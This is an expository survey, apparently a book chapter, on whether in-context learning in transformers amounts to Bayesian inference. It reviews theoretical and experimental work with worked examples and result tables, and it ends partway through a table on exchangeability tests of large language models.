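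The proof that such a model can infer the right concept from an unusual prompt requires the examples to provide more evidence for that concept than the unnatural jumps between them can provide against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by a factor of 8 on average, and each jump favours the rival by a factor of at most 4. The right concept then gains at least a factor of 2 per example, or about 1,000 after ten. If each jump could favour the rival by a factor of 16, the theorem would guarantee nothing. When the condition holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible answer as the number of examples grows.

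This guarantee covers only the most probable answer. The model could rank the right answer first and still give it the wrong probability, which matters for expected-utility calculations because they use the probabilities themselves.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts that weren't in it. The table shows results for the smallest vocabulary, with 64 examples of ten tokens each. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

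| Network | Parameters | Loss on held-out text | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM's lead exceeds the margin of error, unlike the difference between the two larger transformers. The LSTM had the fewest parameters and a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers, yet it learned from prompts much better than they did. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. The result shows that neither size nor average loss determines how well a network handles unusual prompts.

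Rearranging the same four examples also changed the accuracy of a four-layer transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some sensitivity to order is compatible with Bayesian inference here, because order carries information in text from a hidden Markov model. The experiments cannot show how much of the effect was Bayesian, because they measured accuracy and not how closely the networks' probabilities matched the exact posterior predictive.

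### Akyürek and colleagues on linear regression

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, chose a problem for which the exact Bayesian answer has a simple formula. In linear regression, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, possibly with added noise, and the learner must estimate the weights. With a single input, the relationship is y = wx + noise. If the prior for w is a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the Bayesian estimate is

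ŵ = Σ xy / (Σ x² + σ²/τ²),

where the sums run over the examples. Suppose the only example is x = 1, y = 2. Without noise the estimate is 2. If σ² = τ² it is 1, because a large value of y is then partly attributable to noise. Statisticians call this method ridge regression. Without the σ²/τ² term it becomes ordinary least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer of modest size can carry out one step of this calculation, or one step of gradient descent (a method that improves an estimate by repeated small adjustments). More layers allow more steps. The proof constructs suitable weights directly, so it shows that such weights exist but not that training would produce them.

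They then trained transformers on prompts of 40 examples with eight inputs each, using new random regression weights for every prompt. Without noise, the predictions of a 16-layer network almost exactly matched those of ordinary least squares. With noise, they were closest to those of ridge regression, and the Bayesian version of ridge regression fitted best for every combination of noise and prior variance they tested.

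On data without noise, the networks' predictions depended on depth. A single-layer network was closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is the Bayesian prediction for noisy data. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares, which is correct for noiseless data. Of the three works, this one gives the most direct evidence that capacity matters.

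Akyürek and colleagues' evidence comes from conditions that closely match the derivation. They trained the networks directly on regression problems, drew fresh problems from a known prior, and tested on the same distribution. Training on text guarantees none of these conditions. They also used squared error instead of log loss, and the output that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. A network trained this way outputs a single number, so matching the Bayesian mean doesn't show whether it represents its uncertainty correctly.

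### Hahn and Goyal on recombining operations

Xie and colleagues' theory covers a fixed set of concepts, but people ask language models to do tasks that may not appear in any document. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) explains how models can do such tasks by supposing that a grammar generates text from reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating an operation for several countries. The complexity of a task is the number of parts in its grammatical description, and simpler descriptions have a higher prior probability. For a prompt listing countries with their capitals, one repeated operation is a much simpler explanation than coincidence.

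They study an idealised predictor with unlimited data and capacity, and count its mistakes as the number of examples in the prompt grows from zero to n − 1. On average over choices of examples, the total number of mistakes is at most a constant times

R_n + D,

where D is the complexity of the task and R_n is the extra complexity of repeating it n times. If the grammar can express repetition cheaply, so that R_n grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls towards zero.

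Suppose a Bayesian predictor gives a prior probability of 1/1,000 to the rule that determines every answer in the prompt. It must then give the full list of right answers a probability of at least 1/1,000, so its total log loss on them is at most log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits. Whenever its top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit of loss. The predictor can therefore make at most nine mistakes, however long the prompt is.

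This argument also weakens the requirement that test data come from the training prior. An exact Bayesian predictor loses only about 10 bits in total on a rule to which it assigned a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, even if every test prompt uses that rule. The fair coin was a worse case because its prior probability was zero. A trained network is not guaranteed to do as well, because it may approximate the posterior predictive poorly for rare rules.

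Hahn and Goyal tested the theory by training transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters on several kinds of artificial text about 30 objects and 10 functions that link them. Networks trained on text modelled closely on Xie and colleagues' five concepts could not solve any of the test tasks. Networks trained on text from a simple grammar solved the easiest tasks almost perfectly and did better than chance on all groups of tasks. They could also usually combine two functions that never occurred together in a training document. Removing repetition from the grammar made in-context learning impossible, as the theory predicts.

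Their theory also predicts that a model can more easily apply two functions in succession if it writes out the intermediate result, because it can then learn each step separately. Even the smallest network could combine two functions this way, but the largest network could not combine functions that had never occurred together in training unless it wrote out the intermediate result.

Hahn and Goyal found some of the same patterns in a commercial model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on puzzles with strings of letters. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and sooner for simpler tasks. This makes their work the closest of the three to a deployed system, but the evidence is indirect, because many learning methods do better with more examples and simpler tasks. As in the work of Xie and colleagues, the theorem is about the top answer, and the experiments measured accuracy. Hahn and Goyal leave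 open how to extend their bound to networks of finite capacity trained on finite data.

### Separating the model's error from unavoidable error

A more recent theory tackles finite data directly. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error of an in-context prediction into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

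The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty a perfect Bayesian would still have after seeing the same examples.

Suppose a model must estimate the bias of a coin that landed heads 8 times out of 10, and the prior is uniform. The Bayesian estimate is 0.75, and the posterior variance is about 0.0144. If the model answers 0.80, its Bayes gap, the squared difference from the Bayesian estimate, is 0.05² = 0.0025, so its expected squared error is about 0.0169. Better training could remove only the 0.0025. More flips would reduce the posterior variance, which would be about 0.0016 after 80 heads in 100 flips.

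Despite the paper's title, this identity does not show that any model is Bayesian. It holds for every predictor, including one with an enormous gap. The substantive result is an upper bound on the gap for a simplified transformer after pretraining. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where m is the number of features the network learns, N is the number of training prompts and p is the number of examples in each. The number of dimensions in an example is d, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the data.

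More capacity lowers the bound only while there is enough data to support it. If α = 1, d = 2 and pN = 10,000, and we ignore the last term, the bound is about 0.10 with 10 features, 0.02 with 100 and about 1 with 10,000. Since this is an upper bound, a very large network might still do better.

Wakayama and Suzuki also show that if the training data mix several types of task, the error from not knowing the task type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training, the Bayes gap can grow by an amount proportional to the difference.

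The paper remarks that language models train on so much text that essentially only the posterior variance remains. This goes well beyond its theorem, whose proof assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss and that the tasks are numerical and come in a fixed number of types. The proof also assumes a simplified network that gives every example equal weight, whereas ordinary transformers weight examples by their content. In tests on regression problems, however, an ordinary transformer showed the same general pattern.

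### Is every sequence model Bayesian?

A basic objection to this whole discussion is that every language model updates by Bayes' rule in one sense, however badly it predicts. A language model gives a probability to every sequence of tokens. By the definition of conditional probability, its forecast for the next token is the probability of the text with that token added, divided by the probability of the text so far. The hypotheses could be all the possible complete texts, with the model's own probabilities as the prior, and each new token rules out the texts that don't fit.

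A predictor that commits the gambler's fallacy might forecast heads with probability 0.5 on the first flip, 0.3 after a head and 0.7 after a tail. These forecasts still follow Bayes' rule if the predictor is certain that the first flip is fair and that each later flip has a 0.7 chance of differing from the one before. Calling a model "Bayesian" is therefore uninformative unless we specify the hypotheses and the prior.

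The derivation does not avoid this problem. It still works if there is only one source, the whole distribution of training text, but then it shows only that the best predictor of text uses the text's true conditional probabilities. This is correct, but it doesn't involve learning about anything hidden.

One way to make the claim testable is to specify the hypotheses and the prior before looking at the model's forecasts. Akyürek and colleagues did this for regression, and Feder and Urbanke do it for several kinds of artificial sequence. *Universal priors* (2026) uses the same approach and reports that a trained transformer was very close to the exact Bayesian estimator for its training prior. Even a close match is evidence only about the forecasts, not about how the network computes them. Feder and Urbanke say explicitly that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

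Nobody can write down the prior for the text of the internet, so this approach doesn't work directly for large language models. A theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti offers an alternative. It concerns exchangeable data, meaning observations whose joint probability doesn't depend on their order. The theorem says that if a model treats a potentially endless series of observations z₁, z₂, … as exchangeable, its probabilities must have the form

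p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

for some prior π, under mild conditions. In other words, the model must forecast exactly as if there were an unknown θ, such as the bias of a coin, and the observations were independent once θ is known. The converse is easy to see, since changing the order of a product doesn't change its value. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning on such data is Bayesian in this sense if and only if the model treats the observations as exchangeable.

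The claim can now be shown false. With a uniform prior on the bias of a coin, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Any other prior over biases also gives the two sequences equal probability. The gambler's predictor gives them probabilities of 0.105 and 0.245, so no such prior could produce its forecasts, and we can establish this without guessing what its prior might be. Falck and colleagues based their tests of GPT-4 and other models on this idea.

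Passing such a test would not show that a model's prior is sensible. For example, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 treats flips as exchangeable but never learns from them.

A model that fails the test could still be Bayesian. Suppose a predictor gives a 10% chance that someone has sorted the record of three flips to put the heads first, and otherwise uses the uniform prior. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.100 and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.075. This predictor is Bayesian, and since people often sort lists, a model that learned from their writing might reasonably expect some sorting. However, this explanation becomes less plausible as the data accumulate. The first head after a tail shows that the record isn't sorted, and from then on this predictor should treat the order of further flips as irrelevant.

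## Small transformers compared with a known Bayesian answer

Researchers who design the source of a network's training data themselves can compare its forecasts with exact Bayesian ones. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a family of sources and a prior, such as coins for which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
2. Train a transformer on many sequences, drawing a new source for each one.
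3. Run the transformer and a reference Bayesian predictor on new sequences. The reference predictor uses the family and the prior, but has no other information about the source of each sequence.
4. Compare the log loss of the two sets of forecasts.

When the new sources come from the training prior, the gap in loss is the average KL divergence from the log-loss derivation.

### Structure the network has to discover

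Feder and Urbanke applied this method to sources of increasing difficulty. Their coin experiment measured how much the right prior reduces loss. On coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, a network trained only on those biases had a loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 predictions than a network trained on uniformly distributed biases. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

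In a harder source, each token is a label for a pair of items, such as a colour and a shape, which change independently. Two colours and eight shapes give 16 labels. To predict the next label from the current one, a predictor that ignores the pairs must estimate 16 × 15 = 240 probabilities, while one that uses them needs only 2 × 1 + 8 × 7 = 58. The assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the sequence itself. The reference predictor averages over all 259 million assignments that differ by more than renaming the colours or shapes.

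The table shows regret after 1,024 tokens. Regret is the expected extra log loss on the next token, in bits, compared with a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities. Feder and Urbanke trained each network twice.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
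| Transformer, 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian that ignores the pairs | none | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Reference Bayesian predictor | none | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, while the eight-layer networks came within about 0.002 bits of the reference predictor. The eight-layer networks were also wider and had more training than the smallest ones, but the intermediate rows suggest that size mattered more than training. Quadrupling the training of a two-layer network lowered its regret by about 0.014 bits. Using a wider, four-layer network with the original amount of training lowered regret by 0.034 bits in one run and 0.058 in the other.

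The match was worse earlier in the sequence, with a gap of between 0.022 and 0.025 bits after 256 tokens. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the Bayesian forecast is hardest to imitate at this stage because the evidence favours some assignments but does not yet identify a single one.

The gaps limit how much worse a decision based on the network's forecasts could be. By Pinsker's inequality, if utilities lie between 0 and 1, an average KL divergence of D bits changes the expected utility of a next-token choice by at most √(D × ln 2 / 2) on average. After 1,024 tokens, this limit is about 0.03 for the eight-layer networks and 0.19 for the two-layer networks with the least training.

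Capacity had a similar effect on a source with 64 tokens, in which some tokens are common whatever came before, so what follows one token is evidence about what follows the others. After 64 tokens, the gap was up to 0.220 bits with two layers but below 0.007 bits with eight.

### Four tests beyond average loss

Because a low average loss is weak evidence of how a network performs in unusual situations, Feder and Urbanke also worked out how the reference predictor would behave in four such situations and tested the networks on them without retraining. The table gives all results in bits.

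| Situation | Quantity | Reference Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| New rules for both items after 256 tokens | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| The current token has not appeared before | Saving over a uniform forecast | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Copying what followed a token earlier | Saving from using the order of tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

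The first test used a network trained on pairs with a fixed assignment of labels. Scrambling the labels made the two items the network had learned to read from each label depend on each other. A predictor that assumes independence can't use this connection, however long the sequence is. Feder and Urbanke calculated that its regret would approach 2.237 bits per token as the sequence grew. After 1,024 tokens, the reference predictor's regret was 2.299 and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. With the usual labels, the transformer's regret was only 0.066. The transformer matched the reference predictor less closely early in the sequence, with regret 0.209 bits higher after 32 tokens.

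The second test replaced the rules for how the items change partway through the sequence. Feder and Urbanke proved that, for the reference predictor, new rules for both items add exactly twice as much regret as new rules for one. New rules for one item added about 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, so the predicted increase for two was 0.345 bits. The measured increase was 0.350 bits. Any predictor that treats the items separately and alike would show this doubling, so it is evidence that the network had separated the items. The total regrets in the table are better evidence that its forecasts were Bayesian.

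The same test shows that matching a Bayesian predictor can be a weakness. The reference predictor assumes that the rules never change, so when they change after 256 tokens, it still counts those tokens as evidence about the current rules. The transformer made the same mistake, and its regret after 1,024 tokens was about six times as high as in a sequence without a change.

In the third test, the network had no record of what usually follows the current token. It used what had followed other tokens, but only if trained on a source where this was informative. The fourth test compared networks trained on ordered and shuffled sequences. Using the order helped where it should according to the Bayesian calculation, but not where order carried no information.

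These results would be hard to explain if the networks had found some other way to reach a low average loss. However, the largest network had only 26 million parameters, and no source had more than 64 different tokens.

### Networks designed for Bayesian prediction

Some researchers train networks in this way for practical use. In 2022 Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks, which learn from artificial data sets drawn from a prior the designer chooses. After training, the network takes a new data set as its prompt and outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution, without a separate calculation for each hypothesis. A successor, TabPFN, makes predictions from small tables, such as a patient's likely diagnosis given other patients' records.

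These networks show that designers can deliberately train a network to approximate Bayesian prediction. The designers know the prior and can generate as many training tasks as they like, so a poor choice of prior is a more obvious danger than a shortage of tasks. Developers of language models don't know the prior and can't generate unlimited training tasks from it.

### What happens when training tasks are limited

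Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested what a network learns from a limited set of tasks. Each task was a linear regression problem with eight inputs and its own fixed weights. The network saw new examples throughout training, all from the same M tasks.

The Bayesian predictor for this training distribution assumes that every prompt comes from one of the M tasks. It estimates the weights as

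ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²),

where wᵢ are the weights of task i, Eᵢ is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower expected training loss. The best predictor for new tasks is instead ridge regression, which is Bayesian too, but with a bell-curve prior over all possible weights.

Suppose there is a single input and the only training tasks have slopes of 1 and 2. A new task has a slope of 3, and the prompt contains ten examples with x = 1 and y = 3. With σ² = 0.25, the predictor for the training tasks estimates a slope of 2, the closest training slope. Ridge regression with a prior variance of 1 estimates 30/10.25 ≈ 2.93.

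With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they behaved less like it and did much better on new tasks. With 32,768 tasks, they did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks far from any in training.

Raventós and colleagues found that more training on the same tasks moved a network towards the predictor with the lowest training loss only when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more training moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss. The threshold rose only about linearly with the number of inputs, reaching roughly 65,000 tasks for 32 inputs, although the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities rises exponentially.

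They also tested two simple explanations. The first is that the network remembers the training tasks imprecisely. To imitate this, they replaced each task in the Bayesian predictor's prior with a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. The second is that training was too short, but training a smaller network for four times as long did not change its threshold.

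Adding layers to the smaller network or widening it made generalisation harder, raising the number of tasks it needed before it moved towards ridge regression. This is consistent with the log-loss derivation, since a network with more capacity can represent more training tasks and so get closer to the optimum for them.

### A failure of Bayes or a different prior

Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because their forecasts differ from the Bayesian forecasts for the training tasks. That description is correct only for the prior over those tasks. The networks had a higher training loss than the best available predictor, so this contradicts the claim that enough training always produces the posterior predictive for the training distribution.

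Matching ridge regression is consistent with the claim that the network's forecasts match a posterior predictive for *some* prior, because ridge regression gives one. The process that generated the training tasks determined that prior in advance, so the network is Bayesian in a stronger sense than the trivial one in which every predictor is. When Raventós and colleagues instead generated tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, the networks learned the best predictor for that distribution.

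The departure was also useful, because someone who asks a model to do a new task would prefer a prior that allows for new tasks to one that perfectly fits the old ones. But it also shows that the log-loss argument is incomplete, since minimising training loss can't explain why a network would learn the predictor with the higher loss. Networks trained on intermediate numbers of tasks pose a further difficulty, because their forecasts matched neither Bayesian predictor.

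### Trading fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice between the two predictors as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The *memorising* predictor uses a prior over the training tasks, while the *generalising* predictor uses the distribution from which those tasks were drawn. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex because it has to store every task.

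In their account, training gradually shifts weight from one predictor to the other. The log odds in favour of memorising are

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence accumulates. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data needed for each predictor, and they fit a third constant that controls how the penalty depends on the compressed size.

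Suppose α = 0.5, the first term is currently 10 and C is 30. The log odds are −20, so the network behaves almost entirely like the generalising predictor. With nine times as much training, the first term reaches 30 and the two predictors have equal weight. If C were 60, reaching equal weight would take 36 times as much training. Adding tasks increases C and tends to reduce ΔL, so the shift to memorising can take too long to happen in practice.

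This explains why some networks first learn to solve new tasks and later lose the ability. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification, and guessing the contents of an urn from a sequence of balls. They varied network size, prompt length and the number of dimensions, and fitted the three constants separately for each of 72 combinations. The formula predicted the networks' outputs well, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fitted penalty for complexity was smaller for wider networks, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that capacity favours memorising.

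The fit was imperfect. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Some networks also did not fully memorise where the theory predicted they would.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They propose that it is approximately Bayesian given a preference for simplicity and limited learning from each example. But for the networks in transition, the weights their formula puts on the two predictors depend on training and stay fixed while the network reads a prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would update those weights while reading the prompt.

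The difference can be large. Suppose a network gives equal weight to a memorising predictor for coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and a generalising predictor with a uniform prior. After 60 heads in 100 flips, they forecast heads with probabilities 0.80 and 0.60 respectively, so the network forecasts 0.70. The flips are about 8,500 times as likely under the generalising predictor as under the memorising one, so a Bayesian who started with equal weights would forecast 0.60. If the formula is right, networks in transition combine two Bayesian forecasts in a non-Bayesian way.

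Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only makes a network generalise better. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one. They expect such networks to memorise eventually, though perhaps only after very long training. This is compatible with the results of Raventós and colleagues, who measured only the distance to ridge regression. It remains unclear what would happen with tens of thousands of tasks, because neither group could train indefinitely.

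### How the networks compute their forecasts

Feder and Urbanke propose that attention does the counting and the rest of the network converts the counts into a forecast. They build on *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), which identified attention heads that estimate how often one token follows another.

Suppose there are ten possible tokens, and A has appeared three times before, followed twice by B and once by C. When A appears again, attention can retrieve these three continuations. The raw frequency of B is 2/3, but if every set of probabilities for the token after A was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian forecast for B is (2 + 1)/(3 + 10) ≈ 0.23. A different prior would require the same counts but a different formula for converting them into a forecast.

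The proposal could also explain why hidden pairs require more layers. The network would have to count what follows each label, compare the counts to find labels that share an item, and then forecast. Feder and Urbanke present this as a hypothesis because they measured the networks' forecasts but did not examine their internal workings.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. To trace the computation, they replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the forecasts changed. They found four circuits, each closely approximating a different Bayesian predictor. Two circuits used only how often each state occurred, and the other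 two used which states followed which.

The more accurate generalising circuit is an *induction head*. The first attention layer adds information about the previous state to each position. The second attends to positions where the previous state matches the current one, and averages the states at those positions. This works for any chain, including those not in the training data.

The more accurate memorising circuit works out which training chain produced the sequence. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a list of numbers and averages these lists over the sequence:

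φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the state at position i and λ is the encoding. Later layers combine the average, φ, with the current state to make a forecast. Apart from using pairs of states, this has the same form as the simplified transformer in the theorem of Wakayama and Suzuki, although Gibson and colleagues found it in a network that was free to learn other computations.

Gibson and colleagues tested whether φ carries the network's information about the chain by taking φ from a sequence generated by chain B and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then made forecasts for chain B. They also found that φ represented the posterior over training chains better than it represented the counts. This is unusually direct evidence of something like a Bayesian posterior inside a transformer, because changing φ changed the forecasts as a change in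 the posterior would.

### A race between circuits

The circuit a network ended up with depended partly on which one developed first. Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them, while networks trained on more chains suddenly developed an induction head. At 94 chains, the outcome varied with the random starting weights. Some networks developed the induction head early, and others still had not developed it by the end of training.

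Gibson and colleagues explain this as a competition in which the circuit that predicts better early on receives more of the later training signal, so a small lead can become permanent. They tested this explanation by interfering with training. Slowing the development of the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation, with the same architecture and data. Giving the network the identity of each sequence's chain, which made memorising easier, raised the number about tenfold. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* similarly describes the memorising and generalising circuits as largely independent.

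This complicates the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, which implies that two networks with the same size, data and amount of training should make the same trade-off between fit and complexity. Near the threshold, such networks can learn different priors. The trade-off may still describe most networks well, since chance seems to matter mainly near the threshold.

Gibson and colleagues also found that networks just above the first threshold developed an induction head but later memorised the chains. The delay before memorisation grew so quickly with the number of chains that they infer a second threshold, above which memorising would never take over because the circuit can't store enough chains. If so, each side of the dispute about long training could be right for different numbers of tasks. But the second threshold is an extrapolation, because no experiment can show that a network would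 never memorise.

### Beliefs about hidden states

A source can also have a hidden state that changes as it produces tokens. A Bayesian observer then assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every token. With three states, the probabilities might go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle.

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sources of this kind and looked for these points in the networks' activations. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear map from the activations to the triangle reproduced it. For another source, the activations differed between beliefs that led to the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. The network needs this distinction to predict the later tokens well.

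In follow-up work, Piotrowski and colleagues argued that transformers carry out a constrained version of this updating. A Bayesian observer can revise the probabilities one token at a time, but an attention layer has to combine the evidence from all earlier tokens in parallel.

Finding a belief in the activations shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Gibson and colleagues provided stronger evidence of use by swapping φ between sequences, though their experiment involved a fixed set of chains rather than a state that changes within a sequence.

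### What carries over to natural text

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce forecasts very close to Bayesian ones, sometimes through an internal quantity that behaves like a posterior. They also make it plausible that a large language model does something similar for patterns common in its training text. But they are limited evidence about natural text, because the networks were tiny and did worst on hidden structure. Natural text has far more hidden structure than pairs of colours and shapes, and nobody knows how much capacity a network would need to handle all of it in a Bayesian way.

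A deeper problem is that the prior is unknown. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so nobody can count the tasks and compare the number with a threshold. One model might also be on different sides of the threshold for different skills, for example if it treats a familiar quiz format as one of a few known types but applies a general method to sums it has never seen. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes in-context learning as a mixture of algorithms and warns that claims about it may not hold in every setting.

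Feder and Urbanke nevertheless expect some of their results to extend to language models. If a prompt has a structure that the training text ruled out, a longer prompt should not remove the extra loss. If the subject or style changes partway through, the model should adapt as slowly as a Bayesian who assumed there would be no change. They expect models to depart from Bayesian prediction where the training text isn't made up of fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Much of the internet may not meet this condition, since popular passages are repeated many times and the mix of text changes from year to year.

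## Testing large language models on data whose order should not matter

Nobody knows the prior behind a large language model, so Falck and colleagues tested for a property that Bayesian forecasts of exchangeable data must have under any prior. They introduced the property with the example of a clinical trial.

### A half-finished drug trial

A company is comparing a new headache drug with ibuprofen. It plans to treat 100 patients, 50 with each drug, and to record who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, it wants to know whether to stop early. It gives a language model the first 50 records, has the model generate the other 50 one at a time, and calculates the result of the simulated trial from all 100. It repeats the simulation many times and continues the real trial if the new drug does well enough on average.

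The patients are exchangeable, since the order in which they joined has nothing to do with how well the drugs work. A model that treats them as exchangeable must have the *martingale property*:

p_M(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p_M(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1,

where zᵢ is the record of patient i. Given the 50 real patients, the forecast for patient 100 should be the same as the forecast for patient 51. To get the forecast for patient 100, the company has the model generate patients 51 to 99 and averages the resulting forecasts over many runs. The generated patients contain no new information about the drug, so they shouldn't change the forecast on average.

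Suppose 15 of the first 25 patients on the new drug are free of symptoms. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next patient a 16/27 probability of being symptom-free, or about 0.593. If that patient's generated outcome is a success, the forecast for the following patient rises to 17/28, and if not, it falls to 16/28. The average forecast, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 16/27 × 17/28 + 11/27 × 16/28 = 16/27, the same as before. If the forecasts instead drifted up to an average of 0.70 by the last patient, the company would overestimate the drug, and the overestimate would be larger the earlier it stopped the real trial. Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination", because the model's own output changes its forecasts as if it were new evidence.

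The martingale property is not enough to make the procedure safe. A model that forecast 0.593 for every remaining patient, whatever it had generated so far, would have the property but would ignore the uncertainty about how well the drug works. The number of successes among the last 25 patients on the drug would have a standard deviation of about 2.5, compared with 3.3 for the Bayesian, so the company would be too sure of the final result.

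Researchers already use language models to fill gaps in real data. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving a model 10 or 100 complete survey responses and asking it to supply a missing answer. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites Falck and colleagues' results as a problem for replacing survey respondents with models.

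### The data and the three statistics

Falck and colleagues used artificial data so that they would know the correct statistical model. Their coin flips came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Their Gaussian data came from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. Their clinical data recorded in words whether each patient had a fever and whether they had a certain disease, which affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the rest. The researchers told the models in the prompts that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution, which implies that they are exchangeable.

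The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. For the coins and the Gaussian data, each prompt contained n = 20, 50 or 100 observations. The model then generated a path of either n/2 or 2n more, and the researchers collected 200 such paths. They calculated three statistics:

- T₁ is the average of the first half of each path minus the average of the second half. It should be close to zero, and a drift in the forecasts would move it away from zero. For the Gaussian data, they also calculated it for the squares of the numbers.
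- T₂ is the average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ along the paths. When the bias of a coin is unknown, each generated 1 should make later 1s more likely, but the effect should be the same on the next flip as on a flip further away. A model that tends to repeat its last output would fail this check even if its average forecast never drifted.
- T₃ measures uncertainty. The researchers estimated the coin's bias from each generated path and took the interquartile range of the estimates. For a Bayesian, this range shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so it should halve when the prompt contains four times as many observations and the path grows to match.

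Even a perfect Bayesian would not get exactly zero for T₁ and T₂, because the paths are random. Falck and colleagues therefore generated 300 sets of paths from a reference Bayesian predictor with a very flat prior, and counted a model as failing if its statistic fell outside the range containing 95% of the reference values. For the coins, changing the reference prior made almost no difference to this range.

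### Short paths, long paths and uncertainty

| Data | Length of generated path | Result for T₁ and T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 25 flips after 50 | Mostly passed, but GPT-4 failed at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coins | 100 flips after 50 | Failures were more frequent |
| Coins (no GPT models) | 1,000 flips after 100 | Failures were larger, with a steady drift towards 1 |
| Gaussian, mean −1 | 50 numbers after 100 | All failed clearly except GPT-3.5 |
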